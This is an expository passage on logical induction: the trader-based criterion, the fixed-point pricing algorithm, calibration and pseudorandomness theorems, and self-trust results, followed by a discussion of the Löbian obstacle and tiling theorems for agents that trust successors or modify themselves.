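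Traders can also profit from claims nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither prove nor refute either claim alone. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for five dollars in all. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least ten dollars.

The criterion weakens the requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against the reasoner. Someone who has computed a digit of π can still win money from a logical inductor, and an efficient trader can do so for a while. The criterion rules out only an efficient trader that can win unlimited money while risking a limited amount.

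### Buying at 0.2 what comes true half the time

Suppose that the reasoner prices every claim in some sequence at 0.2, and that half of the claims are true. A trader buys one share a day for 20 cents. It gains 80 cents when the claim is true and loses 20 cents when it is false, so its average gain is

0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

or 30 cents a share. After a thousand settled claims it is ahead by about 300 dollars. If the reasoner priced the claims at 0.8 instead, a trader could gain the same amount by selling.

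However, buying every day may not count as exploiting the market. If the claim for day n takes another 2ⁿ days to settle, the deductive process has settled only nine of the claims by day 1,000. In the worst plausible world, the other 991 shares are all worthless, for a loss of nearly 200 dollars. The possible loss grows without limit as the number of unsettled shares increases.

The trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' proof never holds more than one share's worth of open claims, and it buys another share only after detecting a verdict on the last. It may take a long time to detect a verdict because it can spend only a limited number of steps a day on checking, but this only slows its trading. It still gains 30 cents a share on average, and its open share can lose at most 20 cents.

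But this trader buys only some of the claims, and if most of those were false, it would lose money even though half of all the claims were true. The frequency theorem below therefore needs an assumption about which parts of a sequence an efficient trader can pick out.

Continuity also restricts the trader, which can't buy a whole share whenever the price is below some threshold and nothing otherwise. It must instead increase its order gradually as the price falls. This restriction makes it possible to find prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price, it would trade at every price. If its orders change gradually from buying to selling, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

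### How the algorithm sets prices

The main theorem is that a program can produce such prices for any deductive process. The program first builds a list that includes every efficient trader. No program can tell in general whether another program is efficient, so it lists pairs of a trading program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each trading program for the number of steps that its polynomial allows. A trading program that has not output a valid strategy by then makes no trade that day.

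Next, the algorithm caps the traders' budgets. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of one dollar, two dollars and so on. It scales down each copy's orders so that the copy can never lose more than its budget in any plausible world, and stops the copy from trading if the budget runs out. If a trader's losses have a limit, one of its copies has a large enough budget to trade freely. This is the only step in which the algorithm itself consults the list of theorems. Each new theorem rules out some worlds, which changes how much the traders can still lose.

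The algorithm then combines all these copies into one large trader. It multiplies the orders from the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, and lets trader k join on day k. The combined trader can lose at most the sum of b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ over all k and b, which is two dollars. If any trader on the list could gain without limit, the combined trader could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of those gains and lose at most two dollars on the other copies.

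Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing worth buying or selling. We can adjust any trial set of prices by adding to each sentence's price the number of shares that the combined trader would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell, and then replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Since the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged.

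For example, suppose the combined trader would buy three shares of a sentence at a price of 0.2 and sell one share at 0.6, and its order changes at a constant rate in between. It neither buys nor sells at 0.5, so 0.5 is the price. The adjustment also leaves a price unchanged when the trader is buying at a price of 1 or selling at a price of 0, and the trader cannot profit in either case.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the combined trader could gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. Over all days, these gains add up to at most one dollar, so the combined trader doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

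The existence proofs for self-describing probability functions and reflective oracles also rely on fixed points. A program can finish the search here because each day's problem involves only finitely many sentences and an approximate answer is enough.

The algorithm is nevertheless far too slow to use. If the combined trader deals in 100 sentences, there are about 10²⁰⁰ ways to price them in whole cents, and about 10³⁰ combinations of truth values to check for each. The reasoner also runs for much longer than any of the traders it has to withstand. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use, and compare it to Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable but has influenced practical methods for combining the advice of many predictors.

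The weights are another reason for slow learning. Suppose the trader from the worked example is number 100 on the list and never exhausts a budget of one dollar. The combined trader can gain at most one dollar overall and lose at most two on its other trades, so it receives at most three dollars from this trader. But it receives only 1/2¹⁰¹ of the trader's gains. The proof therefore rules out the underpricing only after the trader has gained about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars, which takes about 2.5 × 10³¹ shares at 30 cents a share. The reasoner may correct its prices much sooner, but this argument doesn't guarantee it.

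The algorithm also doesn't address Hacking's concern about the effort that reasoning takes. It assigns probabilities to more and more sentences each day, but it cannot direct its effort towards one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, or skip a digit that is not worth computing.

### Patterns in what is provable

The simplest guarantee is provability induction. Let ψ₁, ψ₂, … be a sequence of theorems, and suppose a single program can generate each ψₙ in time polynomial in n. If Pₙ(ψₙ) is the probability the reasoner assigns to ψₙ on day n, then Pₙ(ψₙ) approaches 1 as n grows. If the sentences are all refutable instead, Pₙ(ψₙ) approaches 0.

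A slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though the axioms do not prove this in general. Running the program on any particular input n proves that the output for n is 0, 1 or 2, but the proof may take 10 days to appear for the first input, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third. Because the claim for each n is still easy to write down, the reasoner is nearly certain of the nth claim by day n once n is large enough, long before it could run the program. If the prices of these claims kept falling below 0.9, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least ten cents.

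Garrabrant and colleagues compare calibrating an estimate before the answer is known to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's work with Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan often produced results without rigorous proofs. Once Hardy had checked enough of them, he could reasonably trust new ones that he could not yet prove.

Assigning a probability to the nth claim on day n is only a convention. The even-numbered and odd-numbered claims each form a sequence that a program can write down efficiently. The reasoner therefore learns to assign correct probabilities to at least two claims each day, and by the same argument it can do so for n² claims on day n, or any other polynomial number.

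Similar theorems cover logical relations between claims whose truth is unknown. In the earlier example of two large primes, a reasoner gave probabilities of 0.25 and 0.3 to two equivalent claims about their last digits. A trader can buy a share in the first claim for 25 cents and sell a share in the second for 30. Once the deductive process proves the claims equivalent, the trader has made five cents in every plausible world, even if the primes are still unknown. For any sequence of such pairs that a program can write down efficiently, the difference between the nth pair's prices on day n must approach zero as n grows.

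Provability induction does not apply to the claims φₙ about digits of π. Some of them are true and others false, and presumably no efficient program can list the true ones. The reasoner needs to give them a suitable probability between 0 and 1.

### Bias that no efficient test can find

Let ψ₁, ψ₂, … now be a sequence of decidable sentences, which means that the axioms either prove or refute each one. Let Tₙ be 1 if ψₙ is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable. To test the reasoner for bias, we give each day a weight wₙ between 0 and 1 and calculate the weighted average of price minus truth:

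[w₁(P₁(ψ₁) − T₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(ψₙ) − Tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The weights determine which claims the test includes and how much each one counts. Their total must grow without limit, and they may depend on the prices as long as an efficient program can write down a continuous formula for them. By the theorem on recurring unbiasedness, the average in every such test comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again, so if it converges, it converges to 0.

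Calibration is the special case in which the weights select the days when the price is in a certain range, such as 0.79 to 0.81. If the proportion of true claims on those days converges, it converges to a value in that range.

Calibration alone is a weak property, because a reasoner can achieve it by deliberately assigning the wrong probability to claims it knows to be true. Suppose that only 60% of the claims to which it assigns probability 0.8 are true. It could also assign 0.8 to an equal number of claims it knows to be true, which would bring the proportion up to 80%. Recurring unbiasedness allows tests on each group separately, if an efficient program can tell the groups apart. A test on only the known truths would show that their assigned probabilities are 0.2 too low.

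If the average never converges, the theorem guarantees only that the bias is close to zero on infinitely many days, and these days may be rare.

### Why sound probabilities can look bad

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence in which this happens. Its claims come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every claim in the kth cluster is that the Ack(k,k)-th digit of π is even, so the claims in a cluster are all true or all false. We can check the first three clusters against a table of π's digits after the decimal point.

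| Cluster | Number of claims | Digit of π | Are the claims true? | True claims so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3rd, which is 1 | No | 0 of 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 7th, which is 6 | Yes | 10 of 11, or 91% |
| 3 | 100 | 61st, which is 5 | No | 10 of 111, or 9% |
| 4 | 1,000 | Ack(4,4)-th, out of reach | Unknown | 10 or 1,010 of 1,111, so 1% or 91% |

A reasoner that cannot predict these digits should give each later claim a probability of 0.5. But each cluster contains about nine times as many claims as all the earlier clusters combined, so the proportion of claims so far that are true is at least 90% at the end of a cluster of true claims and about 10% or less at the end of a cluster of false ones. If even and odd digits both keep turning up, this proportion swings back and forth forever. It passes through 50% only briefly, about a tenth of the way into a cluster whose truth value differs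 from the previous one's.

On almost any day, then, anyone who checked the record of these estimates would conclude that they were badly wrong. By the end of the tenth cluster, the reasoner may have given a probability of 0.5 to a billion true claims in a row, even though it made only one unlucky guess about one digit and kept repeating it.

A trader that disagreed with the price of 0.5 could not profit from these swings. If it buys one share of every claim in the fourth cluster, it pays 500 dollars and gains or loses 500 depending on a single digit. In the next cluster it would risk 5,000 dollars. To limit its losses, it must place much smaller bets, which amount to one even bet on each digit. If it cannot predict the digits, these bets gain nothing on average. It also cannot wait for the answer and then buy the rest of the cluster, because calculating the digit takes far longer than the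 cluster lasts.

One way to avoid the problem is to test the reasoner only on claims that are far enough apart. The theorem on unbiasedness from feedback uses a deferral function f, which maps each day n to a later day f(n) and can be computed in a number of steps polynomial in f(n). We may test the reasoner only on days f(1), f(2), f(3), and so on. A program must be able to determine whether the claim for day f(n) is true, using a number of steps at most proportional to f(n+1), the next test day. The weighted average of price minus truth value then converges to 0.

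Suppose it takes a thousand steps to settle the claim for day 10. The next test can then be on day 1,000. If the claim for day 1,000 takes a million steps to settle, the next test can be on day 1,000,000. A trader that found a lasting bias on this schedule could learn the result of each bet before placing the next, so it could exploit the bias without building up many open bets.

For the clusters, the schedule has to skip almost every claim. After a test on a claim in the fourth cluster, the next test must wait until a program could have computed the Ack(4,4)-th digit of π. The guarantee is stronger than recurring unbiasedness, but it therefore covers very few claims where calculations are long.

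### The digits of π

The remaining theorem concerns the price of each claim instead of an average. It applies to sequences of decidable sentences that look random to the reasoner. Such a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted proportion of true sentences converges to p for every set of weights allowed in the tests for recurring unbiasedness. This means that no efficient method, even one that uses the reasoner's own prices, can pick out an infinite part of the sequence in which the frequency of true sentences differs from p.

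If a program can write down such a sequence efficiently, then Pₙ(ψₙ) approaches p. The proof uses the trader from the worked example. Suppose p is 0.5 and the price keeps falling to 0.2. The trader buys shares on some of the days when this happens, one at a time. Its purchases form a permitted set of weights, so half of the claims it buys must come true. It therefore gains without limit while risking very little, which no trader can do against a logical inductor. The same argument works for any other lasting gap between price and frequency, except that the trader sells when the price is too high.

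If a program can easily write down the claims φₙ, and they are true in a pseudorandom pattern with frequency 0.1, the probability a logical inductor assigns to φₙ on day n approaches 0.1 as n grows. The probability for each claim stays near 0.1 until the reasoner gets better information, and eventually goes to 0 or 1 when the reasoner has time to settle the claim. Inductive coherence could not provide this result.

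A logical inductor's estimate of 0.1 for a particular value of an unknown digit of π depends on the assumption that the sequence of digits being predicted is pseudorandom, which the theorem does not prove. If an efficient method could indefinitely keep predicting even a few of these digits better than chance, the sequence would not be pseudorandom. The inductor would then have to take account of the method, since a trader could use it to make money. The value 0.1 is right only because no efficient trader can do better, so it reflects the limits of the traders as much as the digits themselves.

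The clusters are not pseudorandom in this sense, because their proportion of true claims never converges. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger theorem that uses only patient weights. Weights are patient if, for some deferral function f, the total weight between any day n and day f(n) stays below a fixed limit. If f(n) is late enough for a program to have settled the claim for day n, a test with patient weights cannot count thousands of claims from the same cluster before their digit is known. Assuming the digits are unpredictable, half of the weight then falls on true claims in the long run, and the reasoner's price for the nth claim in the sequence of clusters approaches 0.5.

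A logical inductor can therefore settle on the right probability for these claims and still have a terrible record on most days. A good record up to some date is also weak evidence that its probabilities are sound if many of the claims depend on the same few facts.

### No guarantee for a single claim

All these theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, because traders can make only a limited profit from the mistakes. A logical inductor would therefore still meet the criterion if we replaced its prices for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days with arbitrary numbers.

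No program can calculate, for theorems in general, how long to wait before relying on the prices. Suppose a program could output, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. The price of a sentence that is not a theorem converges to a value below 1. We could then test any sentence by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for a price that is outside some margin of 1 after the day the program gave for that margin. Exactly one search would succeed, so we could decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do for a consistent theory that includes arithmetic.

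The calibration theorems also apply only to decidable sentences, because they compare a sentence's price with its verdict, and a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has no verdict.

Even for a decidable claim, the guarantees apply only to the sequences that contain it. For example, the claim that a certain program outputs 17 on input 32 belongs to the sequence of claims that it outputs 17 on input n, and to the sequence of claims that it outputs n on input 32. A logical inductor must assign good probabilities along all such sequences in the long run, so it cannot easily keep misjudging any recognisable kind of claim. But each sequence can contain finitely many claims whose probabilities are wrong by any amount, and φ₄ could be one of them. The theorems allow the inductor to give φ₄ a probability of 0.9 on day 4 and on every later day until the deductive process settles the claim.

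## Does a logical inductor trust its own later estimates?

The calibration theorems compare a logical inductor's prices with the truth. This section compares its prices today with those it will set on a later day. The idealised reasoner here is the same program at that later stage, whose prices it does not have time to compute today.

### Expected values for unfinished calculations

To estimate a later price, a logical inductor needs expected values for numbers as well as probabilities for sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a logically uncertain variable as a description X that provably fits exactly one number. They consider numbers from 0 to 1. For example, X could be 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 if it is false, or it could be the price of some sentence on day 1,000.

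We might calculate an expected value by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and weighting each by its probability. But an inductor that has not yet worked out that X has only one value might give probability 0.9 to X being between 0.8 and 0.9, and also to X being between 0.9 and 1. The expected value would then be at least 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.53, although X is at most 1. The definition avoids this by averaging the prices of n sentences, each of which puts X above a certain threshold:

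Eₙ[X] = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n)]

Here Pₙ(X > 1/n) is the price on day n of the sentence "X is above 1/n". If the inductor is sure on day 10 that X is 0.5, the first five prices are 1 and the other five are 0, so the expected value is 0.5. The thresholds get closer together each day. In the long run, the expected value of a sum approaches the sum of the expected values, and the expected value of a variable that is 1 if a sentence is true and 0 otherwise approaches the sentence's probability.

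### What the inductor knows about today's prices

The introspection theorem concerns the inductor's opinions about its current prices. Let ψ₁, ψ₂, … be sentences that a program can write down efficiently. For each day, choose an interval from aₙ to bₙ and a margin δₙ, with the margins shrinking to zero. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that:

- if Pₙ(ψₙ) is inside the interval by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(ψₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ
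- if Pₙ(ψₙ) is outside the interval by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(ψₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ

For example, if the inductor prices ψₙ at 0.4 on a late enough day, it assigns probability near 1 to its price for ψₙ being between 0.3 and 0.5, and probability near 0 to that price being between 0.6 and 0.8. The probabilistic reflection schema guaranteed only the first kind of accuracy in full. The inductor has both kinds, but only approximately, and only for prices not too close to the ends of the interval.

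Traders keep the inductor's beliefs about its own prices accurate. A trader's orders can depend on today's prices, so the trader can buy shares in the sentence "today's price for ψₙ is between 0.3 and 0.5" whenever the price is clearly in that range and the shares are cheap. The sentence can later be proved by rerunning the inductor's program for that day, and each share then pays a dollar.

Sentences about their own prices do not break the theorem. Let χₙ be equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its price on day n approaches 0.8. They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you think this claim is: "You will give this claim a probability below 80% at ten tomorrow morning." If you are confident that the claim is true, you have a reason to lower your probability, and if you are confident that it is false,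 you have a reason to raise it. The inductor's price ends up so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. Each χₙ is still definitely true or false, and we can find out which by computing the price exactly. By recurring unbiasedness, the proportion of these sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 again and again.

### Today's price and the later price

Now let f be a deferral function, which gives a later day f(n) for each day n, and let qₙ be the inductor's price for ψₙ on day f(n). On day n, qₙ is a logically uncertain variable. The theorem called no expected net update states that

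Pₙ(ψₙ) ≈ Eₙ[qₙ]

where ≈ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. This is the central equation in approximate form. A more general theorem, expected future expectations, applies to any logically uncertain variables Xₙ that a program can write down efficiently:

Eₙ[Xₙ] ≈ Eₙ[E_f(n)[Xₙ]]

The left side is today's expected value for Xₙ, and the right side is today's expectation of the value the inductor will expect on day f(n).

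To see why a lasting gap is impossible, suppose that ψₙ costs 20 cents today but the inductor expects its price on day f(n), qₙ, to be 30 cents. A trader buys a share of ψₙ for 20 cents and sells, for 30 cents, a contract that will pay qₙ dollars. The contract is a bundle of small shares in the sentences "qₙ is above 0", "qₙ is above 1/n" and so on. On day f(n), the trader sells its share of ψₙ for qₙ dollars and, by introspection, can buy back the contract for about the same amount. It has gained about ten cents, whatever qₙ is. By keeping only one such pair of trades open at a time, the trader can repeat this indefinitely without risking more than about a dollar, which no efficient trader can do against a logical inductor.

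The trader has to detect when day f(n) arrives, so the definition of a deferral function requires f(n) to be computable in time polynomial in f(n), which is the trader's time limit on that day.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the result with a theorem they call preemptive learning. If, for every n, the price of the nth sentence reaches at least p on day n or later, then for large n it is already at least about p on day n. The same holds for upper bounds and for combinations of prices. By introspection, the gap between the price of ψₙ and the expected value of qₙ is nearly zero on day f(n), so it is nearly zero on day n too.

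### The digit of π on the later day

As before, φₙ is the claim that the Ack(n,n)-th digit of π is a 7. Let f(n) be n plus the number of steps that some fixed program takes to compute this digit. Then f is a deferral function because we can find f(n) by running the program and counting its steps.

On day f(n), a trader has enough time to compute the digit and bet on the result. Another theorem about logical inductors implies that the price qₙ is then close to 1 if φₙ is true and close to 0 if it is false, with an error that vanishes as n grows. This holds even if the deductive process has not yet listed φₙ or its negation.

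On day n the inductor cannot tell whether its later probability qₙ will be close to 0 or close to 1. It is nearly certain that qₙ will be below 0.01 or above 0.99, because for large n this statement is provable and easy to write down. If the digits are pseudorandom, it also gives φₙ a probability of about 0.1, and so gives about the same probability to qₙ being above 0.99. Almost all the thresholds in the definition of Eₙ[qₙ] lie between 0.01 and 0.99, and the inductor gives a probability of about 0.1 to qₙ exceeding each of them. The average of these probabilities is about 0.1, so the expected later probability is also about 0.1.

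If f(n) is only 2n, the digit is presumably just as unpredictable on the later day, so the later price is also about 0.1 and the inductor expects almost no change.

### How much stronger is the later stage?

On day n, the inductor competes with traders that run in time polynomial in n. Scott Garrabrant shows in *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* that if we keep only the prices from days 2^(2ⁿ) (days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on), they form a logical inductor against traders that may take time exponential in n.

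The proof turns a trader that succeeds on the chosen days into an efficient trader on all days. Suppose a trader exploits the chosen days and needs 2^(n³) steps to plan its nth trade. For n = 10 that is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, but the trade takes place on day 2¹⁰²⁴. Since 2ⁿ eventually grows faster than any power of n, an ordinary trader has time to copy each trade, and it can make no trades on the days in between. It would then exploit the original inductor, which is impossible. The converse fails because the prices on the skipped days could be arbitrary and might never converge.

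The function f(n) = 2^(2ⁿ) is a deferral function. The inductor's prices on day n therefore nearly match the prices it expects from a reasoner that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit.

### Letting the later stage decide

The expectation equation is not enough for trust, since it can hold towards an anti-expert. The self-trust theorem is stronger, and we can read it as a theorem about delegation. Suppose the inductor lets its later stage decide whether to buy, for p dollars, a ticket that pays a dollar if ψₙ is true. The later stage buys when its own price qₙ is above p. The theorem states that

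Eₙ[1(ψₙ) × wₙ] ≳ p × Eₙ[wₙ]

Here 1(ψₙ) is 1 if ψₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and wₙ is the number of tickets the later stage buys. The left side is what today's inductor expects the purchases to pay, and the right side is what it expects them to cost. The symbol ≳ means that the left side can fall short of the right only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. The price p may change from day to day.

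The amount the later stage buys varies continuously with qₙ. It buys nothing if qₙ is at most p, the fraction (qₙ − p)/δₙ of a ticket if qₙ is between p and p + δₙ, and a whole ticket if qₙ is at least p + δₙ. Here δₙ is a small positive width that a program can compute efficiently.

If the ticket on the digit of π costs 30 cents, today's inductor would refuse it because it expects a payment of only 10 cents. But its later stage will buy the ticket only if the digit is a 7, so today's inductor expects that purchase to pay 0.1 × 100 = 10 cents and cost 0.1 × 30 = 3 cents. It therefore expects to gain 7 cents by leaving the decision until later.

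Dividing both sides by Eₙ[wₙ] gives a conditional form of the theorem. The inductor's current probability for ψₙ, conditional on its later giving ψₙ a probability above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if its current unconditional probability for ψₙ is low. The division is safe only if Eₙ[wₙ] stays above some fixed positive number. If Eₙ[wₙ] shrinks to zero, both sides of the original inequality do too, and the theorem no longer restricts the conditional probability.

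An abrupt threshold would make the theorem false, just as it prevents the self-describing function P from totally trusting itself. Let ψₙ be equivalent to "qₙ is below 0.5". The later price qₙ will be extremely close to 0.5, and today's inductor assigns about equal probability to either side. Suppose the later stage bought a whole ticket for 50 cents whenever qₙ was at least 0.5. It would buy about half the time, at an expected cost of 25 cents, and every ticket would be worthless because ψₙ is false in exactly those cases. Under the gradual rule, the later stage buys almost nothing at 50 cents because qₙ is so close to 0.5. If the ticket costs 49 cents and δₙ is 0.005, the later stage almost certainly buys a whole ticket, which has about an even chance of paying a dollar.

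### A comparison with Total Trust

The self-trust theorem has the same shape as Total Trust, the threshold condition of Dorst and colleagues, but its threshold is gradual and it covers only sentences. A related theorem, no expected net update under conditionals, extends it to other quantities:

Eₙ[Xₙ × wₙ] ≈ Eₙ[E_f(n)[Xₙ] × wₙ]

Here wₙ can be any continuous function of the inductor's prices up to day f(n) that takes values between 0 and 1 and has an efficiently written formula. We can choose a wₙ that is positive only when the later estimate of Xₙ is between 0.69 and 0.71. If that has a reasonable chance of happening, then today's estimate of Xₙ, conditional on it happening, is also between about 0.69 and 0.71. This is an approximate version of van Fraassen's Reflection. The inductor can satisfy it because, by introspection, the later stage is nearly certain of its own probabilities.

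We can also use the later price qₙ itself as the weight. The theorem then implies that today's inductor expects the later price to have a smaller squared error than today's, by

Eₙ[qₙ²] − Eₙ[qₙ]²

which is the variance of the later price as seen today. For the digit of π, the expected squared error falls from 0.09 to about 0. The more the inductor expects its price to move, the more accurate it expects the new price to be.

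In other respects, the inductor's self-trust is weaker than Total Trust. It holds only in the long run, so the inductor could completely distrust its later price for φ₄. The theorems above also cover only the choice between a ticket and a fixed sum, whereas Total Trust justifies delegating every decision.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that builds a successor or rewrites its own program must judge a reasoner whose conclusions it cannot work out in advance. Abram Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

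The Löbian obstacle arises for agents that act only on proofs. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving from its axioms S that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor with the same axioms and rule. To approve the successor, it must prove that any action S proves safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this about a particular action only if S already proves that action safe. The agent would therefore have to prove all the successor's future actions safe itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor.

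An agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. For example, an agent that has Peano arithmetic plus five layers of reflection principles can approve a successor with four layers, which can approve one with three. The sixth agent in this line has only Peano arithmetic and cannot approve any successor that uses all of Peano arithmetic.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the same difficulty for an agent that modifies itself. The agent wants everything it proves after the change to be true, but it cannot affirm this even of what it proves before the change. One remedy is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act on them. The paper also refers to two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and deductive power never falls below a level set at the start. *Working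 through a small tiling result* attributes the obstacle to requiring a fixed-length proof that all future proofs, of any length, are trustworthy. It recovers some self-trust by changing what the agent has to prove about its successors.

A logical inductor avoids the obstacle because it does not have to prove that its later stage is sound. Suppose the later stage will take an action if it gives "this action is safe" a probability above 0.95. If there is a reasonable chance that the later stage will act, today's inductor gives a probability of at least about 0.95 that the action is safe, conditional on the later stage taking it. But this covers only the beliefs of later stages of the same program. An agent also has to trust the rule that turns those beliefs into actions.

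### Agents that keep their decision rule

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies decision rules that an agent has no wish to change. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to alter them. The paper also follows Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's Vingean principle, which requires that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting its actions.

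Their main theorem concerns an early version of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. For each observation, the agent picks the response with the highest expected value according to the probabilities it had before observing anything. The theorem gives conditions under which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Consider a robot that could rewire itself tonight so that it will take the north road tomorrow. The theorem makes five assumptions, which in this case amount to the following:

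- Rewiring fixes one later choice and cannot force further rewiring.
- Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and then taking the north road anyway.
- The robot expects tomorrow's choice, if left to its decision rule, to turn out at least as well as the best particular road it could name tonight.
- The road that the rule would pick on its own is also the one that goes best with tonight's action.
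- The robot knows that it will follow the rule tomorrow.

Rewiring is then worth no more than the best combination of an action tonight and a road tomorrow. Taking the best action tonight and leaving tomorrow's choice to the rule is worth at least as much as that combination, so the robot gains nothing by rewiring.

The fourth assumption rules out failures of coordination. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will probably be red, it will press red under this decision rule, so it could gain by changing the rule.

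The third assumption is the weak point. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent need not predict its choice, but it must estimate the choice's value as well as if it could. They think this requirement almost violates the Vingean principle.

A logical inductor's self-trust looks like a natural replacement. In the ticket case, today's inductor expects its later stage's choice to do at least as well as buying the ticket now or refusing it, without knowing which the later stage will choose. But Demski and colleagues explain that logical induction does not yet support a suitable updateless agent. Such an agent relies on its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. The agent would also need probabilities for its possible future states of belief, but a sentence listing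 all the prices on a later day is far longer than any sentence the inductor prices today. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the length of these sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would lead to a tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to prove the theorem without assuming logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what one knows. It lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by up to ε, and shows that this error does not grow in the rest of the proof. If the agent instead learns the values of its options over many rounds, then under the paper's assumptions the average strength of its preference for modifying itself shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

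The basic version of this result assumes that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in the other. In the paper's example of what can go wrong otherwise, one action is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's other choice, and a second action is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better in both cases. But if choosing the first is a sign that the other choice will be the bad one, and choosing the second is a sign that it will be the good one, the first action seems to be worth 0.2 and the second 0.8. The result also holds without this assumption if the agent keeps trying every combination of choices, in an ever smaller share of rounds. The paper leaves open the case of a successor that runs its own separate inductor.

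A vanishing average is also a weak guarantee against permanent changes. If an agent strongly preferred to modify itself only in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it would have that preference just seven times in the first million rounds, and its average preference would still shrink to zero, even though a single permanent modification is enough to end the process. Demski and colleagues raise the related problem that an agent cannot learn how good permanent changes to itself are, because it never observes all their consequences within a finite time.

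### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Several doubted that the Löbian obstacle would affect real systems. Soares (2016) quotes their objections and answers them on MIRI's behalf in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*.

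One reviewer thought the problem would probably not arise for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Soares agrees with most of this and points out that people more or less manage to trust themselves. He sees the purpose of the research as turning such intuitions into mathematics, and cites the forthcoming paper on logical induction as a recent success.

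Another reviewer expected practical agents to reason by rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helps. Soares replied that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that could not work, and that sentences written to contradict the reasoner's own output cause trouble outside logic too.

The same reviewer suggested simpler solutions, such as adding enough reflection principles for any chosen number of generations, or letting an agent improve some of its parts as long as they kept certain weak properties. Soares says that MIRI tried dividing the agent into parts and found that it did not help. He accepts that a finite supply of reflection principles helps in a sense, but he thinks the obstacle is a symptom of a gap in our understanding of abstract reasoning, which adding principles would not close. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*,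 the post announcing Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, defends the work more cautiously, saying that progress on the Löb problem may not bring anyone closer to building a safe system, but that a precisely stated difficulty is rare and worth working on.

The self-trust theorem supports the first reviewer's point, since a reasoner that relies on probabilities does not need to prove its own soundness. It also supports Soares's reply about rules of thumb, because trusting a later self whenever its probability for a sentence exceeds a sharp threshold is a simple rule that fails on a self-referential sentence.

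## Can it estimate what it would conclude with unlimited computation?

In this section, the idealised reasoner is P∞, the limit that a logical inductor's probabilities approach if it runs forever. The self-trust theorems hold for every deferral function, however fast it grows, but they do not extend to P∞, because a deferral function must return a specific day and the inductor does not reach the limit on any day.

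The prices of a single sentence φ converge, so from some day onwards they all stay within 0.01 of one another. On every later day n, the claim "my price for φ on day f(n) is within 0.01 of today's" is true, and running the program until day f(n) would prove it. These claims are easy to write down, so by provability induction the inductor becomes nearly certain of them. The claim "my limiting price for φ is within 0.01 of today's" is also true once n is large enough. But provability induction applies only to theorems, and in general no finite run of the program proves this claim, because the price could always move again later.

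The trading argument for self-trust fails for a similar reason. It relies on buying back a contract once the later price appears, but a contract paying P∞(φ) dollars may never come due.

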